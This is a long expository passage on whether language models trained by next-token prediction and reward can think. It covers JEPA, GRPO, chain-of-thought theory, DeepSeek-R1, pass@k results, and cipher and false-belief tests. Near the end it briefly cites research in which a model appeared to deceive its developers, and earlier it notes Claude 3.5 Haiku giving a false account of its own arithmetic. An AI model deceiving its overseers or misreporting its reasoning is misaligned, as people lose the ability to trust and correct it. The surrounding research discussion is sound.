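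The standard answer gets the animal out of the room, but only by adding a goal. The 90% functions as a desire, although the theory's term for it is "expectation", since the animal's actual forecast of being fed is 50% at most. If we reverse the preference, so that the animal "expects" hunger 90% of the time, staying scores 0.11 and going still scores 0.51, so it stays. Researchers can also choose the number after seeing what the animal did. *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception* applies the same account to an agent that satisfies its hunger and to a prisoner on hunger strike, who prefers a future with more justice. Litwin and Miłkowski's objection to predictive processing therefore applies here too.

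Language models avoid the dark-room problem during pre-training because developers choose the text. A model that chose its own text, and was still trained only to lower its loss, could settle on one token repeated forever. A system that selects its own input therefore needs some goal besides minimising prediction error. It is less clear that thinking requires such a goal. A goal explains why an animal leaves the dark room, but a person who stayed there could still do long division in their head.

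### Predicting states instead of tokens

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has a different complaint, that language models predict the wrong thing. In a 2022 position paper he proposed the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. It converts an observation into an abstract description, a list of numbers, and predicts the description of a later observation, given what the agent does in between. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual descriptions.

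Abstract predictions can leave out detail that nobody could predict. A system that predicts every pixel of a street scene has to guess how each leaf on a tree will move, while a driver only needs to know where the cars will be. Text has a milder version of this problem. A language model has to divide its probability between "the meeting starts at nine" and "the meeting begins at nine", although the choice hardly matters. Cui, Zhang and colleagues report in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) that predicting abstract states was more robust than predicting raw input when observations were unpredictable and when planning was difficult.

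JEPA can fail in a way that resembles the dark room problem. If the system gives every observation the same description, it predicts perfectly but learns nothing. Designers therefore have to add something to the training that keeps the descriptions informative.

In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) replies that LeCun poses a false choice between language models and world models. He defines a world model by its possible states, its possible actions, a rule for how actions change states, and a starting point. In a language model, the state is the text so far, the only action is adding a token, and the rule is that the new token goes on the end. Under this definition, language models are a very restricted kind of world model.

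This argument proves little, because the rule contains no information about the world. It also describes a typewriter, which has text so far and a way to add to it. Dubois accepts that the rule is trivial and that all the content is in how the model picks the next token. His better point is that the Othello network's internal activity tracks the board, even though its tokens are only moves. LeCun's objection that a model predicts tokens and not states is true of the model's output, but may be false of its internal activity.

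Dubois also describes intermediate designs, which researchers have trained to predict several tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, or their own next internal state. These can all learn from ordinary text, of which about 10^13 tokens are available. A full JEPA needs records of an observation, an action and the next observation, and Dubois estimates that only about 10^9 of these exist. He agrees with LeCun that current language models cannot plan with such a model while acting in the world.

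The intermediate designs show that a network can predict abstract states without taking account of actions, though LeCun proposes both changes. Whether or not it takes account of actions, the network still learns by reducing prediction error, so LeCun's criticism doesn't support the view that prediction can produce only calculation.

### Living bodies

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks being alive matters, but his main claim is about consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. His earlier book, *Being You* (2021), traced conscious experience to the predictions a brain uses to keep its body alive, such as those about temperature and blood pressure, whereas a computer running a language model has no metabolism to regulate.

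Seth writes that today's AI systems are "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways". His case therefore counts against machine thinking only for those who believe that thought requires consciousness.

Other writers do connect the body with meaning. *The Problem of Meaning* starts from the complaint that the information in a computer means something only to its users. The paper suggests that an artificial agent might have a standard of its own if it had to keep its expected free energy low, because things could then go well or badly for it. It also considers the objection that such an agent might be only a model of an autonomous being, as a simulated storm is only a model of a storm. Clark makes the related point that thirst and hunger are predictions that matter to an animal because its survival depends on them.

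This matters for Smith's requirement of commitment to the world, which a language model probably fails to meet. The modest definition of thinking requires less. Having a body that can starve explains why an animal would think about food, but it is hard to see why working out whether 91 is prime would require one. Acting to stay alive does not guarantee a rich model of the world either. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues describe a worm, *C. elegans*, with fewer than 400 nerve cells, whose brain activity mostly reflects its own repertoire of movements and very little of its surroundings.

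### Learning from other people's experiments

Clark compares a language model to someone who has a huge library of past experiments but can't do any new ones. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked what a system that had learned only from such records could do if it were allowed to experiment.

One experiment used small artificial systems with five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The connections changed in every round. An expert program first set each variable in turn to a high or low value to test its effect on the others, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A transformer learned only by predicting the expert's actions, without taking any actions itself. In its training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly.

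The researchers then let the network act in systems where D had the strongest influence on E, or passed on the strongest influence. The network experimented, discovered the connection and used it, scoring close to the best possible result. Simpler strategies, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or choosing the variable most correlated with E, matched its choices less well. It had to intervene during the test to succeed, as watching was not enough. In a version with ten variables, the network learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for combinations it had not seen tested together.

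They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In a text game, one feature of an object (its colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the model had to find out which. It could change an object's features and see whether choosing it was rewarded. Its prompt contained four example games, in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. The model could then succeed in a new game where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well, so this is evidence of what the model can do with good help.

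Judea Pearl argued that a system which learns only from observed data can learn only associations, whatever its objective. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a learner can passively receive data that records interventions. In the lamp example, a true written report that someone forced the red lamp on and the blue one lit up is as informative as doing it oneself. Text also contains explanations, which can separate causes that the observations leave mixed together. In another of their experiments, the rewarded object always stood out in several ways at once. Networks that had learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when different objects stood out in different ways.

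So a network can learn how to find causes through experiments without doing any experiments during training. The trained network's later choices depended on what its own experiments had revealed, even in cases excluded from its training, which is a step towards responding to reasons. However, somebody had to do the original experiments. The systems were also tiny, none contained causal loops, and the expert acted almost perfectly.

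Lampinen and colleagues accept that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning. They cite a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements normally by sight. This is good evidence that learning some skills requires action, but few people would conclude that the kittens in the baskets could not think.

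### Is a model that runs code still passive?

In early 2024, Clark wrote that text-predicting AIs had no practical way to act on the world. *Predictive Minds* similarly concluded that language models fit the theory of active inference except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. It also gave reasons to expect them to gain one soon.

Many current systems can write a program, run it and read the result. Suppose a model suspects that a program crashes when a list is empty. It runs the program with an empty list and gets an error. It changes one line, runs the program again and gets no error. This is the same kind of test as forcing the red lamp on, and the result comes from the computer itself rather than from a person's description of one.

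The model's weights stay the same throughout. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues define passive training as training on data that someone other than the learner selects, so a passively trained model can still act later. The network in the five-variable experiments also had fixed weights during the test. It kept the results of its interventions in its activity, which was enough for it to choose correctly. With fixed weights, the next conversation starts without the discovery unless the model has saved a note, but people with severe amnesia also forget their conclusions and can still reason.

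Running code gives a model contact with computers, but not with cats or cups. If Clark is right that acting anchors knowledge, the case that a coding model understands words is strongest for those such as "crash" and "empty list", and much weaker for "fragile". The answer would then vary by subject, even within one model. Some of the model's debugging skill may also come from post-training.

Some contributors to the 2024 paper have since been more cautious about the need for action. In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) compare three ways to develop AI with bodies: more passive training on human data, interaction with the physical world, and interaction with people as well. They say agency may prove unnecessary if the data are large and varied enough. Pezzulo and Cisek, in their 2026 paper with Nuzzi, say it is unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental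 limits. They add that active and passive learners might end up with similar representations of some subjects, such as space.

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston think that learning only from human data may limit what a system can learn, because it is confined to what people know and have expressed. But a reader can sometimes combine facts that no single person has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described the effects of fish oil on blood, while another described abnormal blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He proposed fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment. Swanson had a lifetime of experience acting on the world, but not of treating circulation disorders. Testing his proposal required a clinical trial.

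## Does training by reward change the answer?

The models that people now use for hard problems in mathematics and programming were further trained with rewards for correct answers. Someone could therefore accept that these "reasoning models" think and still deny that prediction taught them to. Someone else could reply that the rewards only brought out an ability the models had already learned through prediction.

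### One round of reward training

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries things, and a score for the results determines which of them it becomes more likely to do again. For a mathematics problem, the score can be 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. One round works as follows:

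1. The model writes several complete solutions to the same problem, drawing tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives the solution a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program works out each solution's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary).
4. Gradient descent pushes up the probability of every token in the solutions with a positive advantage, and pushes down the probability of every token in the others.

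Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO also limits how much a single round can change any token's probability, and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

All the tokens in a solution share the credit, so if a right solution contains a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too. If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so rewards only work on problems that the model can already solve sometimes. A network with random weights would practically never solve one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular 20-token solution is about 1 in 10^100. Prediction training gets a language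 model to the point where rewards can start to work.

### The form stays the same, but the objective changes

GRPO's basic step uses the same difference between probability and outcome as the worked example with "all", "the" and "your". But the outcome is now 1 for the token the model picked, and the program never compares that token with what a writer wrote. The program then multiplies the difference by the solution's advantage. Say the model picked "the", with a probability of 0.33, in a solution with an advantage of −0.58. The gradient for "the" is −0.58 × (0.33 − 1), or 0.39. Subtracting that from the score for "the" makes it less likely next time.

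After training by reward, the model still gives a probability to every possible next token, but its objective is no longer to predict that token. If three in ten writers make the same mistake in a sum, the best predictor gives the mistake a probability of 0.3, while training that rewards correct answers pushes that probability towards zero.

Training by reward weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that any intention a language model had would be to predict the next token, since that is what developers train it to do. A reasoning model's last stage of training rewards something else. Bender and Koller's octopus argument is unaffected, because rewarding a network for getting a sum right does not put it in contact with the things words refer to, such as bears.

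Reinforcement learning has its own prediction error, which people sometimes confuse with the loss. This *reward prediction error* is the reward a system gets minus the reward it expected. An older method called PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict at any point in a solution how much reward will follow. GRPO has no value model and uses the group's average reward as the expected reward, so a correct solution in the example has an error of 1 − 0.25, or 0.75.

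This error measures how much better or worse an attempt went than expected, not how well the model predicted a piece of text. A model that always solves a problem has zero reward prediction error on it, even if it words its solutions so oddly that it would have a high loss on any textbook's version. Likewise, neuroscientists have linked the firing of dopamine cells to reward prediction error, but that is not evidence that the cortex works by minimising errors in predicting sensory input.

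### Why writing out the steps helps

Reward training on such problems tends to produce models that write a long *chain of thought*, the intermediate text before the answer. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) give a simple demonstration of why this might help. They asked eleven language models to add five four-digit numbers, such as 1,204 + 3,310 + 2,005 + 4,121 + 1,350. They then set the same sums with the correct running totals already written in, which here are 4,514, 6,519 and 10,640, so the models only had to add the last number to the last total. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 5% right to 96%, and Llama-2-13b from almost none to 61%. The experiment shows how much correct steps help, but it does not show that a model would get those steps right itself.

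Writing out the steps helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can only use what the layers below it have computed. This limits how many computations the model can do one after another for each token. A longer question gives each layer more to process at once but doesn't add any layers. When the model writes a token and reads it back, it runs through all its layers again, starting from a result it already has.

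A ball starts under the first of five cups, and someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 4 and 2. The ball moves to cup 3, then to cup 4, stays there during the third swap, and ends up under cup 2. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap needs only one easy step per token, however long the list is, whereas a model that has to answer immediately must work through the whole sequence within its layers.

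In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer can compute with chains of thought of different lengths.

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, which do not include tracking the ball through a list of any length |
| Grows with the logarithm of the question's length | At most slightly more |
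| Grows in proportion to the question's length | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the ball |
| Grows as some power of the question's length | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the table depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, and the abilities assume a slightly idealised transformer. The results also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The limits apply to questions of unlimited length, so a deep enough network could still track 1,000 swaps without writing anything, if training found the right weights. It would combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. No such shortcut is known for some other problems, such as working out everything that follows from a long list of if-then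 rules. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different measure, showing that a transformer that writes *T* steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, proved related limits that hold for any transformer, however it was trained. In their experiments, small transformers that wrote out their working solved puzzles like the one with the cups at every length, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased the working before the answer, with or without reinforcement learning. In open reasoning models with up to 32 billion weights, erasing the working cut accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points.

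Putting the sentences of the chain in random order did no harm, but scrambling the tokens did as much harm as erasing them all. A finished chain often states the answer somewhere, so at the end the model may only need to find it. The experiments therefore show that the model works out the answer while it writes the chain, but not that every sentence does what it appears to do. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is a reason not to assume that it does.

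The transformer's design limits how many serial steps a network can compute for each token, whether the network was trained by reward or only to predict. Either kind of network can get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. The argument that next-token predictors are too shallow to reason may be right about a single token, but not about a model that reads its own working.

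### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the DeepSeek report, describes the best-known test of reward training. The researchers took a model that had only had pre-training and trained it with GRPO, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. They rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. They prompted it to reason before answering but did not specify how.

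The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school pupils. Its solutions grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when reviewing a solution, which the researchers call an "aha moment". Training rewarded neither length nor checking, so these habits spread because solutions that had them were right more often.

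But the base model already scored 15.6% before training by reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports in an appendix that the base model's pre-training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and so a lot of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models. The base model learned from this text by predicting it, but some of it may have owed its quality to OpenAI's post-training. Guo and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models already have considerable potential for reasoning, and that hard problems, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring it out.

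### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether reward-trained models can solve any problems that their base models can't. They used *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right, so a model's score depends on how many attempts it gets.

| Model | Chance on problem A, per attempt | Chance on problem B, per attempt | Average solved in one attempt | Average solved in 128 attempts |
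|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in every family of models they tested. The reward-trained models were well ahead on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its reward-trained version at 128 attempts. In another training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The base model also gave high probabilities to solutions that its reward-trained version had written, though the researchers checked only two problems.

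Some of those successes could be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. They saw the same reversal in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely. However, the programming models they started from had already been through some post-training, so this result is weaker evidence about prediction alone.

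Reward training turned rare successes into reliable ones. That makes a large practical difference, since a student who handed in 128 solutions, only one of them right, without saying which, would not pass an exam. But even a few correct solutions are strong evidence that prediction can teach a network to go through valid steps, because a long derivation is very unlikely to come out right by accident.

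Yue and colleagues also tested *distillation*, in which a small model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The small model then solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the researchers allowed. Distillation normally uses the ordinary next-token loss, so in these experiments prediction extended the range of problems a model could solve, while reward narrowed it. But the stronger model had learned to write those solutions partly through rewards, so prediction alone doesn't explain the gain. The result does show that what a network learns from prediction depends heavily on the text it has to predict.

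Researchers still dispute how far the findings about reward extend. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion weights, trained by the methods of early 2025, and leave open whether much more reward training would eventually let a model solve problems its base model can't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reward training can do this if a curriculum guides it. This is plausible, because practice on easier problems may take a model from never solving a hard problem to solving it occasionally, and rewards can then reinforce those successes. Repeating this many times could take a model a long way from where it started.

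Larger base models show the same rare successes. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a newer base model, two other companies' base models with 35 and 120 billion weights can occasionally solve difficult tasks without being shown examples. It also mentions a "reasoning stage" after which testing with many attempts is especially informative. A current base model may therefore have been trained on far more worked reasoning than the name suggests.

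### Better answers from the same weights

If reward training mainly makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of choosing tokens might do the same without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried drawing whole solutions in proportion to the fourth power of the probability a base model gives them, so that a solution twice as probable as another came up 16 times as often.

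Sharpening over whole solutions can favour a less likely start if it leads to a more likely complete solution. Lowering the temperature doesn't do this, because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model can start a solution in two ways. Start A has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single continuation. Start B has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two equally likely continuations, so each complete solution that begins with B has a probability of 0.3. Raising each token's probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them lowers the chance of picking A from 40% to 16%. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole solutions raises it to 61%, because 0.4^4 is more than twice 0.3^4.

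Calculating this for every possible solution would be impossible, so Karan and Du approximated it. Their program has the model write a stretch of text, goes back to a random point and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then chooses between the old and new versions using a rule based on the model's own probabilities, and repeats the process many times. The program never checks whether an answer is correct or changes the model's weights. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, got right when it gave one final answer to each.

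| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpening whole solutions | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reward training on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

In mathematics, a low temperature alone closes two thirds of the gap between the base model and the reward-trained one, and the new method closes most of the rest. So before any training by reward, this base model already tended to give higher probabilities to correct solutions than to wrong ones, though ordinary sampling hid much of that.

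The method needs almost nine times as many tokens, so reward training is still useful for getting good answers with less computation. The comparison also covers only three small models, one of which had already been through instruction training. Reward training barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse, so outperforming reward training on that model proves little. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which proposes a refinement of the method, used the same three models, so it does not show whether the result holds for large ones.

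### When does it pay to stop and think?

Writing "wait" earns no reward in itself and delays the answer. Hanna and Corrado asked why reward training would favour such steps. They define thinking as actions that lead the agent to do something that earns more reward later, even though the actions themselves earn none and don't change the outside world.

They build on the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It specifies an agent's possible states and actions, how actions change the state, and the rewards. Rewards lose value with delay, for example by 10% per step. A *thought MDP* adds thought states and thought actions. A thought action changes only the agent's thought state, which can change what the agent does next. In a language model, the thought state is the working written so far, and the ordinary actions are the tokens of the final answer.

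Their first example is a corridor with ten positions and a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states. In one it always walks left, and in the other it always walks right. It starts in the state that makes it walk left. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch its thought state and then walk right. The general condition for learning to take a thought action is:

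0.9 × (value of carrying on in the new thought state) > value of the best immediate action

Thinking can therefore emerge only if the agent already has a better way of behaving that the thought can switch on. In the corridor, that was the habit of walking right. Hanna and Corrado suggest that pre-training gives a language model many such habits, and that written thoughts activate them. Their addition experiment tested this condition, and all eleven models met it, since the running totals made a right answer more likely. Hanna and Corrado did not then train those models by reward.

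After ten rounds, the agent in the corridor walks straight to the right from every position without thinking first. Hanna and Corrado prove that the best possible agent never thinks, because each thought delays the reward and a perfect agent would already know what to do. Their proof assumes that the agent can learn any rule for choosing actions, but a transformer cannot, because it has a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more serial steps than one pass allows, no choice of weights lets the model answer correctly straight away, so writing out the steps stays worthwhile however long training continues.

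They also tested the idea in a simulated grid of 25 squares. A transformer first learned to imitate an agent that wandered between two opposite corners. The agent usually produced the symbol A before heading for the lower right corner and B before heading for the upper left. The symbols had no effect on the grid. The researchers then rewarded the transformer for a task it had never seen, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left.

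The network learned the task quickly. It produced A, went to the lower right, produced B and went to the upper left. When the researchers blocked the symbols, it learned much more slowly. Networks without imitation training never learned the task, with or without symbols, because they never reached a reward by chance. Learning to imitate required predicting the other agent's next action, so in this small case the network acquired the skills through prediction and learned to combine them through reward.

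Hanna and Corrado define thinking by what a step does for the agent, whatever the step is about. Someone who lies awake wondering whether numbers exist, and gains nothing by it, is clearly thinking on the modest definition but not on Hanna and Corrado's. Their definition also counts the symbol A as a thought, because it leads to a reward. Whether A is about the lower right corner, or only sets off a habit of walking there, would depend on what else the network could do with it. This network could do very little with A, but a language model can use a total it has written down to finish a sum, check an earlier step or answer a different question.

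## Which tests would tell thinking from calculation, and what have they shown?

A model that can use one result in several ways behaves differently from one that has learned a single habit. With carefully chosen tasks, researchers can look for such differences without examining the network's internals. A test result favours one view over another only if it is more likely under that view.

How strongly a pass on an exam suggests that a system reasons depends on how likely a simpler system would be to pass it. Suppose a system that reasons would pass 90% of the time, and a system that has memorised similar questions would pass 80% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the tested system reasons by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, and a fail multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or one half. If the memorising system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by nine.

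Critics also have to say what test results they expect. In Searle's Chinese room argument, a man answers as well as a native speaker without understanding Chinese, so no test score could count against the argument. Other critics hold that prediction teaches a network only associations from its training text, and they should expect it to do worse as problems become less familiar. Defenders who think a network can learn general methods should expect those methods to work on unfamiliar problems too. Six kinds of test bear on this disagreement.

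### One cipher, likely and unlikely messages

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived their tests from the training objective. Language models are trained mainly to predict internet text, so they expected a model to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. Biologists reason similarly about birds. Clark's nutcracker hides thousands of seeds and has to find them months later, so it should have a better spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on hidden seeds, and it does.

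One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". Each coded message has exactly one solution, however odd it sounds. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of word salads such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With a shift of 12, it decoded a sentence about something "not exactly planned from the beginning" as one about being unprepared for the apocalypse.

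Bayes' theorem explains why a partly learned rule would produce such errors:

probability of a solution ∝ how well the code fits it × how common it is

Suppose the right word is "ward", and the model's rough grasp of the cipher makes the code fit "ward" 20 times as well as "word". If "word" is 50 times as common in English, the model gives "ward" a probability of 20/70, or 29%. If "word" were the right answer, a model with the same rough grasp would give it 99.9%. How common the words are would not affect the answer of a model that had fully mastered the cipher, because the code would fit only one of them.

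The clearest comparison uses a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 got 51% right when decoding gibberish into ordinary sentences, but 21% when encoding ordinary sentences into gibberish. Difficulty with individual letters probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a sample of 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely answers are harder for these models, not impossible. They mostly asked for answers without any written working.

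The following year, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that learned through rewards to write a chain of thought. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. On most tasks, it did nearly as well on rare versions as on common ones, but a gap reappeared when the examples were harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

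These scores are now dated, but they show that the likelihood of text can still influence a model after training by reward. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, which probably included a great deal of prediction, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two objectives. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites earlier evidence that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well with the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse with others. It finds that prompts which set out a strategy help most with the uncommon shifts, possibly because they tell the model how to continue from Z back to A. If so, part of the problem was a step that the models could carry out when prompted.

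A ten-line computer program would decode every message perfectly, and nobody would say that it thinks. Decoding unlikely messages as well as likely ones therefore can't be what separates thinking from calculation. The cipher results support the narrower conclusion that these models had not fully learned the rule and used their knowledge of English to compensate. Someone reading a smudged letter, who is certainly thinking, also uses knowledge of the language to work out the unclear words.

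### Small changes to familiar stories

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs by telling them stories in which a character is mistaken. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should think it contains chocolate. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well on such stories as nine-year-olds. But the stories are famous, so the model could have learned the usual answer without keeping track of anyone's beliefs.

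In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the stories so that the usual answer became wrong. In the original story, GPT-3.5 put the probability that Sam believed the bag held chocolate at 99%. The probability was still 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend had told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box. GPT-3.5 put the probability that Mark himself would think the cat was still in the basket at 99%.

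When the question was which snack Sam loved, however, the model favoured popcorn in the story with the transparent bag. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, because an accidental extra space in the prompt had reversed the answer. Such an effect is hard to explain if the model was working out what Sam believed.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should say it has learned to multiply with 99% success. The argument holds if memorising is the only good explanation of the failure. But someone who understands multiplication may also get 213 × 261 wrong without paper because they lose track of the digits. Researchers need to find out which step went wrong before drawing a conclusion from a failure.

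In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) changed the transparent-container story slightly, one step at a time, to spell out different things that the model might be failing to infer. In their version, Anna is delighted to find a container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

| What the changed story makes explicit | GPT-4's accuracy |
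|---|---|
| Nothing more than that the container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The fourth and fifth rows show that neither the longer story nor the mention of something in Anna's mind accounts for most of the improvement, though either might account for some of it. GPT-4 seems mainly to have failed to infer that someone who looks at something recognises it. When the story stated this, the model usually combined it with the contents of the container to reach the right answer. With the same help, GPT-3.5 was right only 54% of the time. Pi and colleagues conclude that such models go beyond matching patterns but lack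 a robust human-like grasp of other minds.

Keller and Eisenmann attribute the errors to the fact that a model trained on language has never seen a transparent bag. The table does not fit this explanation well, because stating that anyone could see inside made no difference. A sceptic could add that understanding minds includes knowing that people recognise what they look at, so the most helpful sentence supplied some of the understanding that the test should measure. The experiment still rules out the simplest account, that GPT-4 had only stored an answer to this kind of story.

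Researchers can also prevent memorised answers by writing new stories. Keller and Eisenmann describe one study in which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on newly written questions about other minds. In another, by Kosinski, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as six-year-olds. These results are harder to explain by memory than success on the famous versions.

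Altered problems in other fields give similar results. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that language models do markedly worse on counterintuitive probability problems than on standard exercises, though many of the former need only elementary ideas. Models that write out their reasoning generally hold up better. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures the effect of details that should not affect the answer to a physics problem. Its measure is the largest fall in the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the right answer, compared with the original wording:

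sensitivity = largest value of [log(probability before) − log(probability after)]

An ideal solver would score 0. An irrelevant variable produced a score of at least 0.5 in 12 of 35 sets of problems, meaning the right answer lost at least 39% of its probability. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is small and no longer recent, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models. The method is more useful than counting right answers because it can detect an influence too weak to change the answer.

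### Would passing show an understanding of minds?

A model might pass every false-belief test using a different method from people. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that people use a theory of how hidden mental states cause behaviour. Someone who sees Joanna crying has to infer that she is in pain, but in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as "crying". A network could therefore learn which words for mental states go with which situations, and answer the test questions from those associations.

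Tiehen argues that language models must use this second route, relying on Judea Pearl's claim that a system can't learn about causes from statistics alone. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues weaken that claim, because text contains other people's experiments and explanations. But models could still use the second route even if Pearl's claim is wrong, so a high score on stories can be weak evidence.

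Tiehen instead proposes testing whether models use an understanding of minds unprompted. People do this in nearly every conversation, such as when they persuade, plead or lie. He argues that a model that understood people should do the same in pursuit of its goals, and he sees little sign of this. However, a model could understand people very well and have no goals that would lead it to deceive them, and developers train assistants to answer questions, not to plead. Tiehen accepts that experiments by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in which a model appeared to deceive its developers, are relevant evidence against him.

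### Harder versions of the same puzzle

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The method is the same for any number of discs, so a solver that has grasped it should not suddenly fail on taller stacks.

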